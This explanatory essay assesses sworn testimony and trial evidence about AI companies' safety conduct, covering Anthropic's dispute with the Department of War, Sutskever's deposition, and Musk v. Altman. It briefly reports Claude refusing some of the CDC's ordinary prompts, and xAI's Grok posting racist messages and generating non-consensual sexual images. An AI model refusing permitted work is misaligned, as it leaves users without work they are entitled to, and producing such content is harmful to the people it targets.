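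Other sworn statements concern matters that the government could not easily check. Kaplan said that Anthropic's training and testing of Claude had led it to consider the model unsafe for the two banned uses. The department could not easily have seen the company's internal results and didn't have to contest this claim to defend its decision, so its silence is almost no evidence of how thorough the testing was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the department the same reasons in emails before the lawsuit, and those emails are better evidence that the company held this view.

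Sweeping statements need to be checked against the rest of the file. Ramasamy swore that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. In 2025, however, Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. Ramasamy's statement may be defensible, because Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome, but someone who read only that statement would not know about the problem.

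By contrast, the details in Michael's declarations made his accusations look smaller. His memo said that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Under penalty of perjury, he explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to a usage limit. Kaplan swore that Anthropic had never sought to dictate how the government conducts its missions. Both men may have described the talks honestly. A requirement to call for an exception is a real constraint on a commander in a hurry, but it is much narrower than a general right to approve operations.

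Michael was bolder outside court, accusing Heck on X of misleading people. He wrote that she had attended only 20 minutes of four months of negotiations, and said he couldn't wait for the "UNDER OATH phase". When *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* pointed out that declarations are already under oath, Michael replied that nobody had cross-examined the witnesses yet. He had a point, because if Heck missed most of the talks, she knew only second-hand what people said in them. But he could have sworn to his own version, and Lin noted in March that his declarations did not dispute Heck's description of the talks as "cordial and amicable".

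Michael's own email hurt his account more than any declaration did. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo, he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin treated this as further evidence that the stated reason for the label was a pretext. She was also unimpressed by Michael's sworn assertion that the department had considered less drastic measures, because he gave no details and there was no discussion of such measures elsewhere in the record.

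On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion of Claude under another law. The two judges in the majority wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) summarises the opinion as holding that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

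The ruling weakens any claim that the courts have cleared Anthropic, but it gives little reason to doubt what Ramasamy said about deployed models. In an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same court had noted that the department relies on Anthropic for "regular updates to Claude". A new version could pose a risk even if Anthropic can't change the old one. Sworn testimony also can't settle how much risk the military should accept, because that is a matter of judgement.

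### A false citation in a sworn statement

A sworn declaration by Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, contained a falsehood, though everyone who handled it may have been honest. Chen signed it on 30 April 2025 in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit brought by music publishers. The two sides were arguing over how large a sample of Claude's prompts and answers Anthropic had to hand over, and Chen cited an academic article to support the company's position. The publishers' lawyers found that no article with that title and those authors existed.

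One of Anthropic's outside lawyers explained that she had asked Claude to format the citation. Claude gave the correct link but the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers missed the error, which Anthropic called "an honest citation mistake", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025). Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen wondered how the error had survived the manual check that the law firm said it had done. She struck the paragraph and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025). She then ordered a sample of 5 million, between the 1 million that Anthropic wanted and the 25 million that the publishers wanted, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's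 Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025).

The threat of perjury could not have prevented this, because it applies only to people who know that a statement is false. The judge's reaction seems understandable. Chen had declared the whole document true, including a line that a lawyer and a chatbot had changed, and she evidently didn't catch the change. A reader can reasonably wonder how closely she had read the rest, though a garbled title is weak evidence about whether she understood sampling. The publishers caught the error because anyone can look up an article. If the same mistake had been in a figure from Anthropic's internal tests, they might never have found it.

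## Depositions and trial testimony: answers under cross-examination

A witness who signs a declaration can leave out whatever might hurt her side. In a deposition or at trial, the other side's lawyer can ask about it, and she has to answer, refuse, or say that she doesn't remember.

### How a deposition works

Most depositions take place in a law firm's conference room, without a judge. A court reporter swears in the witness and takes down every word, and the session is often filmed. A deliberate lie about something that matters to the case is perjury, as it is at trial. The federal rules limit a deposition to one day of seven hours, not counting breaks, unless the parties agree to more or a judge orders it. The lawyer who demanded the deposition normally questions the witness first, followed by lawyers for the other parties.

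Deposition transcripts are full of objections, but most don't change the testimony. A lawyer says "object to form", meaning the question is badly worded, and the witness answers anyway. A judge rules on the objection only if somebody later wants to use the answer. An instruction not to answer is more serious. The rules allow it only to protect a privileged communication (such as advice from a lawyer), to enforce a limit set by the court, or to pause the deposition and ask a judge to stop abusive questioning. A lawyer who simply thinks a question is irrelevant is supposed to object and let the witness answer.

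If the witness or a party asks in time, the witness gets 30 days to review the deposition transcript and list corrections, with reasons. The witness can change the substance of an answer, though the federal appeals court for the western states doesn't allow corrections that contradict the original testimony. The corrections are usually on a separate sheet, so a news story may quote an answer that the witness has since changed.

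Under Rule 30(b)(6), a party can also depose a company. The party lists the subjects, and the company has to choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person with whatever information it can reasonably obtain. An engineer can truthfully say she doesn't know whether a model went before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, but the company's representative has to learn the answer if it is in the board's records. This kind of deposition is probably the best tool in civil litigation for finding out what an AI developer did across many releases. But the representative often has no personal knowledge and prepares with help from the company's lawyers, so the answers are only as good as the records and colleagues they rely on.

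At trial, lawyers can read a deposition aloud or play the video if the witness is too ill to attend or is more than 100 miles away. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley and from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's appearance. Musk testified in person, and William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, used Musk's deposition to confront him over a 2018 term sheet for OpenAI's for-profit arm. Musk admitted that he hadn't read the whole document, and Savitt pointed out that Musk had said much the same several times in the deposition. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who posted updates from the courtroom, reported that the document was apparently four pages long.

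When one side plays part of a deposition to the jury, the other can insist that the jury also hear any other parts needed for fairness. People outside the courtroom have no such right and usually see only the pages that a lawyer chose to attach to a filing.

### What two lawyers got from Ilya Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. As a director, he voted to fire Altman in November 2023, then supported Altman's return within days. He left in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. Musk didn't sue him, but Musk's lawyers questioned him in San Francisco on 1 October 2025.

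Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked about a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and McCauley, before the firing. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view and that he had thought the right response was "termination". He had kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent it by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

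Sutskever's answers are nearly conclusive evidence that he wrote the memo, told the directors what he thought of Altman, and wanted Altman gone. They add much less on whether Altman lied, because a witness who confirms his own accusation is still only one witness. When Molo asked whether he had been careful, Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful". He also said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

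Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, went through the memo asking how he knew each thing.

| Claim in the memo | Source, according to Sutskever | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor, pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Not with Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman | Murati | Not with Brockman |
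| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticised him | Screenshots, at least some of them from Murati | Not with Diane Yoon, whom the memo placed at the meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how he would run the company | Partly his own experience | He was one of the two people involved |

When asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it "didn't occur to me". He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

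The claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator had passed through at least two people before it reached Sutskever, and Lightcap may have heard it from someone else. To use invented numbers, a reader might start with a 20 percent probability that the claim is true. Treating Sutskever and Murati as independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise that to 69 percent. Counting them as one source would raise it to only 43 percent, or 27 percent if the reader also lowered that source's ratio to 1.5 because the claim had passed through so many people. The evidence against the claim includes a first-hand account from Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, who wrote in 2024 that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

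Eddy's questions did less to weaken the last claim in the table. Sutskever knew what Altman had told him about the company's management, although he presumably relied on Pachocki for what Altman had told Pachocki. Sutskever called the conflict between the two accounts lying, but Altman could also have been avoiding an argument or have changed his mind between the two conversations.

The memo did suggest that the directors talk to certain people, which is what a careful author with second-hand information should do. Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had done so.

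Eddy then showed him a newspaper article about the firing. He agreed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He gave a similar period at trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. So he probably had a conclusion in mind before he collected the screenshots. They could still be accurate, but the memo's length would then reflect how hard he was looking as well as how much there was to find.

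Little of this concerns safety conduct directly. Two former employers' opinions of Altman and Brockman can't show how OpenAI tested a model. The memo also has a much more relevant passage about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

### The equity question and the missing pages

Molo asked Sutskever how much his OpenAI shares were worth, since a witness with a large financial stake may testify in ways that protect it. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the question was private and irrelevant and told him not to give a number. Sutskever replied that he had to obey his attorney. Neither privacy nor irrelevance is among the few permitted reasons for refusing to answer, and Sutskever later said he knew of no other reason to keep the details secret.

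A refusal like this is poor evidence of guilt, because the lawyer made the decision and the witness went along with it. Sutskever did say that he still had a stake in OpenAI, that it had grown in value since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. He therefore had a financial reason to be gentle with the company, which makes his criticisms of its chief executive a little more trustworthy. But he also had reason to defend his own vote to fire Altman, and he now runs a competing company. Knowing the exact value of his shares would not show which of these motives mattered more.

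A widely read copy of the transcript has fewer than 30 of at least 353 pages. It jumps from page 132 to 166, from 169 to 300, and from 312 to 349. One gap begins just after Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman, so the answer is missing. Many of the surviving pages are about the equity and about a second memo, critical of Brockman, which Musk's side didn't have. These pages probably became public because the lawyers were fighting over those subjects at the time, not because anyone chose them to give a fair picture of OpenAI.

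When the questioning ended that evening, Molo said the deposition was still open because of the shares and the Brockman memo. Agnolucci answered that Musk's lawyers had never asked for the memo and that she wasn't bringing her client, co-founder Sutskever, back. A magistrate judge ordered him to sit for a second deposition that autumn, so even the complete October transcript is only part of what he has said under oath.

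### Rosie Campbell on the safety teams

Rosie Campbell was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who tried to file a brief in 2025, which she signed as Rosemary Campbell. Musk's lawyers called her to testify on 7 May 2026, which allowed OpenAI's lawyers to cross-examine one of the twelve.

Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. She belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how to reduce them, including the risk that a few companies would end up with most of the power. She testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward products and eliminated both her team and Superalignment, a team that worked on keeping AI under human control. Staff could look for other jobs at the company, but she found none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. About half her team also left, according to a Business Insider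 article reprinted in Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, quotes her saying that "it would be difficult to achieve the mission" without such work.

She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

Her account of the teams is strong evidence that OpenAI closed them. She was on one of them, hundreds of colleagues would know if she was wrong, and a witness for the other side agreed. That witness, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, also testified that other teams had taken over some of the research and that about 200 people at the company work on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

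Kolter's number doesn't contradict Campbell, because it covers people who build guardrails, test models, investigate misuse and write rules for how models should behave, while she was talking about long-term risks. "Some of that research" could mean nearly all of it or very little. To find out whether OpenAI cut its work on long-term risks, one would need to know how many people did that work before and after the teams closed, and how much computing power they had.

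Kolter's one other useful detail was that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". The minutes should show whether it made those requests. The requests may not have led to delays, however, and the fact that there were only two could mean either that most models were ready or that the committee seldom objected.

Campbell also said that Microsoft, which had access to OpenAI's models, released a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. A court can establish whether this happened from the date users first got access and the date of the review. Campbell worked at OpenAI at the time but may not have handled the release. If she learned of it from colleagues, she can swear only to what they told her.

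The episode reflects worse on OpenAI if its managers knew about the launch and allowed it, because they then bypassed their own review. If Microsoft went ahead without telling anyone, OpenAI had too little control over its partner. The reprinted Business Insider article includes the India launch in its account of GPT-4 Turbo, but that is a later model and a separate dispute.

Later the same day, Molo asked David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side had hired at $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without review. Schizer said that a chief executive who withholds such information is "a big problem". He was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his answer is not evidence that those facts are true. The same would apply to an unpaid expert who had no first-hand knowledge of the test.

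### What OpenAI's lawyers got from Campbell

On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether Campbell understood that developing AI takes huge amounts of computing power, like the computing power OpenAI gets through its deals with Microsoft. The question was really about funding, because OpenAI's defence was that it needed investors to pay for its mission. Campbell agreed only in part, accepting that commercial products needed the computing power but saying it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

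Campbell also said that xAI, Musk's company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This is weak evidence about xAI, because she hadn't worked there. It is better evidence that she wasn't simply trying to help Musk, whose lawyers had called her, since someone doing that would have said she didn't know. It also limits what her criticism of OpenAI can mean, because OpenAI could have fallen well short of its promises and still have been more careful than a competitor.

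The trial also revealed that she had signed the staff letter of November 2023 demanding Altman's return. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes the Business Insider story, she said she had feared OpenAI would otherwise collapse into Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her explanation is plausible, but she gave it two and a half years later, and it conveniently fits her present views.

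Campbell's testimony included facts that nobody could have learned from the 2025 brief. The brief set out what its twelve signers agreed on, so it didn't need to mention that Campbell, one of the signers, had once asked for Altman back, or how she rated Musk's own company. Jurors also heard facts tied to her individually: which team she had been on, what happened to it, and why she resigned.

She signed a letter supporting Altman, for reasons the letter didn't give, and later signed a brief against his plans. If a signature on the letter wasn't a vote of confidence in Altman, the twelve signers of the brief may not all have had the same reasons either.

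The brief sets out a whole argument about OpenAI's charter without a lawyer interrupting, and anyone can read all of it, whereas most people know Campbell's testimony from a few sentences that reporters picked out. The brief is more informative about who should control OpenAI, but the testimony is much better on what the company did with its safety staff.

### Musk on safety

Musk told the jury that nobody who hopes to profit from AI should control it, because it might otherwise end up "killing us all", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Savitt didn't dispute the danger but asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Savitt meant a system card, the document in which OpenAI describes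 a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests.

That exchange is the most informative part of Musk's testimony on safety. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and when Savitt gave him the chance to describe how the company handles safety now, he offered a theory about profit instead. The theory may be right, but a reader can judge it without relying on his sworn word. His testimony therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about OpenAI's recent safety conduct.

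Musk also played down how far his businesses compete with OpenAI, testifying, "No, Tesla is not pursuing AGI." Savitt then displayed a post from 4 March 2026, less than two months earlier, in which Musk had written that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI". Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, presents this as a flat contradiction. Lopatto and Robertson recorded Musk's explanation that Tesla would probably make AGI in the long run but isn't making it now.

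Musk's sworn answer was at least misleading, because "pursuing" normally includes a long-term goal and he had publicly announced that goal. Both statements could still be true if read literally. The answer matters for safety because Tesla is a for-profit company, and by the test Musk had given the jury, it shouldn't be building AGI either. When Savitt raised the same point about xAI, Musk accepted it and said the profit motive was a problem across the board.

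An older email does more to explain his views. In 2016 he wrote to associates at Neuralink, another of his companies, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because there was less urgency and Google's DeepMind was moving fast. On the stand he called this speculation. When he wrote it, he seems to have been more worried about losing the race than about investors being a bad influence.

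Joshua Achiam, then a safety researcher and now OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified about the February 2018 meeting at which Musk told staff he was leaving. Achiam said that Musk seemed to want to race toward AGI, and that Musk called him a jackass when he objected that this was unsafe. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) also covers the exchange. Musk had testified that he might have said "don't be a jackass" but hadn't called anyone one. Piedmont Exedra reported that colleagues soon gave Achiam a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

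The trophy never went into evidence, but for a reader it is better support than anyone's memory eight years later that Musk made the remark, though it can't show what he meant to do at Tesla. The people who ordered it weren't expecting a lawsuit, and the joke makes little sense unless Musk had said something similar.

Brockman was at the meeting too. According to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, he testified that Musk intended to pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety, and quoted Musk as saying that there was no purpose "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". The quotation is milder than Brockman's summary. Musk may have meant that caution at one laboratory is useless if its competitors have none, which many people who care about safety also believe. Financial interests could have biased both witnesses, since Brockman's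 stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Achiam had sold more than $10 million of shares. But 50 or 60 people attended the meeting, so inventing the whole exchange would have been risky.

Savitt made Musk look inconsistent and self-interested. That helped OpenAI in a case about who had betrayed whom, but it gave readers no reason to think better of the company's safety work, because a hypocrite's accusation may still be correct.

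### Questions nobody asked

Lawyers cross-examine to win claims, and Musk's claims concerned a charity and its money. Piedmont Exedra reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI." She also restricted what Musk's expert Stuart Russell could say about catastrophe. When Musk's remarks about profit opened the door to questions about xAI's record, she allowed only limited questioning and excluded the safety details of particular products. That spared OpenAI as well as Musk, who avoided questions about xAI's chatbot, Grok, which had posted racist messages and made sexual images of people without their consent.

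The same thing happened in Sutskever's deposition. Eddy asked where Toner lived, whether she attended board meetings in person, and whether she had wanted OpenAI to merge with Anthropic after the firing. Sutskever recalled that she was the director most supportive of a merger. These questions could help a lawyer make the directors look inexperienced or biased, but they don't help a reader judge whether the directors were right to worry. Toner testified that the board's main concern was Altman's leadership and relations with investors, not the safety of ChatGPT, so even the best evidence about the firing is only partly about safety.

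Some witnesses are good at avoiding questions. Musk accused OpenAI's attorney, Savitt, of trying to trick him and argued over the wording of simple questions, and the judge had to tell him to answer yes or no. Atkins (2026), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Atty Of Tricking Jury In Fiery Cross*, called the session "combative, and at times comical". Musk avoided elaborating on xAI because SpaceX, which had bought it, was preparing to sell shares to the public. The next day he gave many more plain answers. Each side had a fixed number of hours, so arguing with the questioner also used up OpenAI's time.

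A lawyer's question isn't testimony, but it can mislead. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. A listener could conclude that nobody had and that Musk made it up, but there may well be no public record of a private conversation.

Forgetting is a harder problem than evasion because even an honest witness can't avoid it. Sutskever's deposition came almost two years after the firing, and in the published pages he says more than a dozen times that he doesn't remember something. He couldn't confirm the month in which he had left OpenAI. When Eddy asked how he had obtained a screenshot of texts between Brockman and Altman, he said he didn't remember. She asked whether it had come from Murati, and he answered, "Oh, I think they came from Mira Murati, yes." The transcript doesn't show whether he really remembered at that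 moment or accepted a reasonable suggestion after hours of questions in which the answer had so often been Murati.

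## Trial exhibits and verdicts: what the court admitted and what it decided

Trial lawyers rely on documents written at the time of the events partly because memories like Sutskever's fade. A judge can admit a document, or both sides can accept it, without anyone deciding that its contents are true.

### How a document becomes an exhibit

Suppose a plaintiff's lawyer finds the email imagined earlier, "We're shipping Thursday without the safety review," among the files an AI company handed over. She first gives it an exhibit number. These numbers usually start with PX for a plaintiff's exhibit and DX for a defendant's. Both sides may list the same document. In Musk's trial, PX 306 and DX 1048 are the same text messages between Mira Murati and Satya Nadella from the days around Altman's firing, so a count of exhibits would include that conversation twice.

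The lawyer then has to offer enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that the email is what she claims it is. A company has little basis for calling an email from its own servers a forgery. This step establishes that someone at the company wrote it, but the writer could still have been mistaken.

The email must also be relevant, which under the federal rules means that it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that the fact matters to the legal claims. Almost any likelihood ratio other than exactly 1 meets the first condition. The email would plainly be relevant in a suit over harm the model had caused, but a judge might exclude it from a suit about a charity's money.

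If the company objects that the email is hearsay, the objection should fail, because the federal rules don't treat a party's own statements as hearsay when its opponent offers them. For a company, those statements include what employees write about their work while they have the job.

The rule helps only the opponent. If another engineer wrote on the same day, "Review done, all clear," the company generally couldn't use that email to prove that the review took place. It could try the business records exception, but a casual email usually doesn't qualify. The exception covers routine records made at the time by someone with knowledge, such as a log of completed reviews, unless the circumstances make them untrustworthy. So the hearsay rules tend to make the exhibits from a company's files more embarrassing than the files as a whole, even before the lawyers choose which documents to offer.

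Even if the email passes all these tests, the judge can exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

Lawyers avoid many of these arguments by agreement. In Musk's case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California told the parties to put an "S" on the exhibit list next to each document that both sides accepted as admissible. The judge didn't have to examine those documents. The parties also signed a 56-paragraph list of undisputed facts, which is firmer evidence than most exhibits because opponents agreed on it.

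### Brockman's diary

Greg Brockman's personal journal was probably the best-known document in the trial. Musk's lawyers obtained it in discovery. Brockman is a defendant, so his words weren't hearsay when Musk's lawyers used them against him. In an entry from 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote about what he and Sutskever should tell Musk, who wanted them to commit to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit.

In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the journal entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", as The Next Web reported. She was ruling on summary judgment, so she wasn't finding that he did.

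OpenAI replied the next day with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which sets phrases that Musk's lawyers had quoted beside longer extracts from the same notes. A "b-corp" here means a for-profit company with a public purpose.

| Phrase in Musk's filing | Nearby text in the notes | Effect of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk asked "how do we transition from non-profit to something" of that kind | Undermines Musk's use of the phrase |
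| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | "it's not super clear how we get there" | Changes little |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | "statement must be, right now we have these concerns" | Helps Brockman |
| "we weren't honest with him in the end" | "the true answer is that we want him out" | Hurts Brockman |

In the third row, Musk's lawyers then quoted Brockman's remark that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". Read alone, the remark could suggest that Brockman was worried about being caught, but the next line in the notes is a draft of what to tell Musk instead, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. Brockman seems to have been looking for a statement that wouldn't turn out to be false, which an honest negotiator would do, though a careful dishonest one might too.

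Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds that Brockman meant to mislead Musk. The phrase alone might have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the probability to 75 percent. Read with the surrounding lines, the phrase might have a ratio of only 1.5, which would raise it to 60 percent. The last row of the table is a reason not to go lower, because OpenAI published the line about wanting Musk out even though it hurts Brockman. The company also acknowledges in its commentary that the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board.

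OpenAI also made cuts, leaving a gap in the middle of its longest extract, and it added emphasis in red. The Next Web reported that the journal is hundreds of pages long and that OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's use of it "staged for maximum misrepresentation". As with a deposition, OpenAI could insist at trial that jurors also see any other parts needed for fairness. Since December 2023, a hearsay objection can't prevent this in federal court.

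Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), covering the trial, reported that he called the journal a stream of thought whose notes sometimes contradicted each other. That description is convenient for him, but the November entry fits it. In that entry he wants the for-profit company, says he would still prefer the nonprofit to joining Tesla, and lists quitting as a third option.

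In another 2017 entry, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about it at length, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Local News Matters reported that Brockman said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked Brockman whether he had given back the other $29 billion of his stake, and Brockman eventually conceded that he hadn't.

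Brockman's journal is better evidence of what he wanted in 2017 than his testimony is. He wrote the journal for himself, years before the lawsuit, whereas in May 2026 he was a defendant explaining a fortune to a jury. A routine record would have a larger advantage over the testimony, because Brockman was already quarreling with Musk when he wrote the journal and foresaw "a very nasty fight". People also justify themselves in diaries. The testimony is still useful because only Brockman could explain his shorthand, and his explanation of the billion dollars doesn't contradict the entry.

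None of this helps much in judging OpenAI's safety conduct. The November entry is about money and control, and it dates from before the company had a commercial product or had published its charter. At most, it is weak evidence of how seriously one of OpenAI's leaders took a commitment. The other exhibits weren't conclusive either, at least on the main dispute. Two weeks into testimony, a Bloomberg Law reporter wrote of being unable to point to a "smoking-gun document".

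### What the judge allowed

On 25 March 2026, a month before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on eleven requests to limit the evidence. The table is based on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

| Subject | What the judge decided | Her main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of OpenAI's restructuring by the California and Delaware attorneys general | Excluded the documents; let witnesses mention that talks took place | Nobody from either office would testify |
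| The law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's firing | Excluded the findings; let witnesses say that OpenAI consulted lawyers | Testing the investigation would need a "mini-trial" |
| xAI's business and its bid for OpenAI | Allowed most of it | It bore on Musk's credibility and financial motives |
| Musk's private life | Excluded questions about ketamine; allowed his politics, a 2017 trip to the Burning Man festival and his relationship with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director | OpenAI had no other evidence that he used ketamine or of its effects |
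| Three OpenAI experts who might repeat each other | Allowed all three | Each side could decide how to use its hours |
| Stuart Russell's four opinions about AI | Allowed three | The fourth relied on other people's estimates of the risk of extinction |
| A Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal | Excluded testimony that quoted it | It was hearsay, and its author would not testify |
| An Economist article by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Allowed their testimony about it | They wrote it |
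| A former OpenAI executive's posts about why he left | Excluded them | They were hearsay and irrelevant to the other use Musk proposed |
| A Microsoft expert's family litigation | Excluded it | It had no bearing on his expertise |
| David Schizer's opinions on Microsoft's conduct | Excluded them | Musk's lawyers had agreed not to ask |
| An estimate of Musk's share of OpenAI's value | Allowed it | Objections to it went to its weight |

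These rulings weren't final. If one side raised an excluded subject, the other could ask the judge to reconsider. Lawyers could also use excluded material to challenge a witness's credibility after discussing it with the judge.

### Is excluded evidence unreliable?

One argument for ignoring whatever the judge kept out is that the rules of evidence exist largely to protect jurors from material they can't safely rely on, and an experienced judge applied them here after hearing from both sides. If she thought nine jurors who would sit through three weeks of testimony shouldn't see something, the argument goes, a reader who has seen far less should be even more careful with it.

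In most of these rulings, the judge did not assess whether the excluded item was likely to be true, so exclusion alone does not show that an item is unreliable. Hearsay is riskier, though, because it is untested, and the ruling on Russell's fourth opinion was directly about reliability.

Her treatment of the two articles depended on whether their writers could be questioned. Toner and McCauley could be questioned about their own words in *The Economist*, while no one who wrote the *Journal* article was going to testify. She didn't compare the articles' accuracy. The directors' article includes second-hand material, such as senior leaders' complaints to the board about a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman, and the *Journal*'s reporting might well contain details that neither director knew.

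The former executive's posts are more relevant to safety. The order doesn't name him, but the posts date from 17 May 2024 and explain why he left. He is almost certainly Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team. That day Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Gonzalez Rogers gave two reasons for excluding the posts, neither of which concerned whether they were accurate. She first held that they were hearsay. Musk's lawyers then offered them for another purpose, to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn any earlier. She rejected this too, because Musk had already said that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture, and had hired lawyers to look into it.

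Timing may have made the difference, because Leike posted the day after his last day at OpenAI, and the rule that lets an opponent use employees' statements covers only those made during their employment. If he had made the same complaint in an internal email a week earlier, Musk's lawyers could probably have offered it against OpenAI without breaking the hearsay rule. They might still have had to show that it was relevant to a claim about a charitable trust.

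The posts therefore still deserve the considerable weight they had before the ruling. Leike knew first-hand whether his team was short of computing power, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Altman, who had the most reason to disagree, replied that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do". This is some confirmation, though it is vague and doesn't concede the point about computing power. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he may have had an interest in making OpenAI look worse. "Shiny products" is also a judgement about priorities, and a fair-minded colleague might have disagreed. The claim about computing power is the most trustworthy, because OpenAI's own usage records could disprove it.

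Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded WilmerHale's findings for reasons that also apply outside court. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board hadn't fired Altman over product safety. Musk objected that OpenAI was choosing which parts of its confidential legal advice to reveal. The judge didn't want OpenAI to gain credibility from a prominent firm's "independent investigation" when nobody could examine how the firm had done the work. OpenAI has published only a summary, so outsiders can't check the work either. The summary deserves a little weight because a firm of that standing has a reputation to protect, but its statement about product safety is about the board's motives, not how well OpenAI tested its models.

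California's agreement with OpenAI differs because the document itself wasn't in doubt. OpenAI had made it with the state's attorney general in October 2025, and neither he nor Delaware's attorney general objected to the restructuring. Gonzalez Rogers noted a clause providing that the agreement had "no impact on any other case". She wrote that without a witness from either attorney general's office, OpenAI could give a one-sided account that Musk's lawyers couldn't test by cross-examination. Readers can learn what OpenAI promised from the agreement itself.

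During the trial, the judge also excluded a text exchange between Musk and Brockman. According to Local News Matters, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement two days before jury selection. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge would not let OpenAI's lawyers ask Brockman about this because they should have asked Musk when he was testifying. Her reason was procedural, so the text, if genuine, is still good evidence of Musk's hostility.

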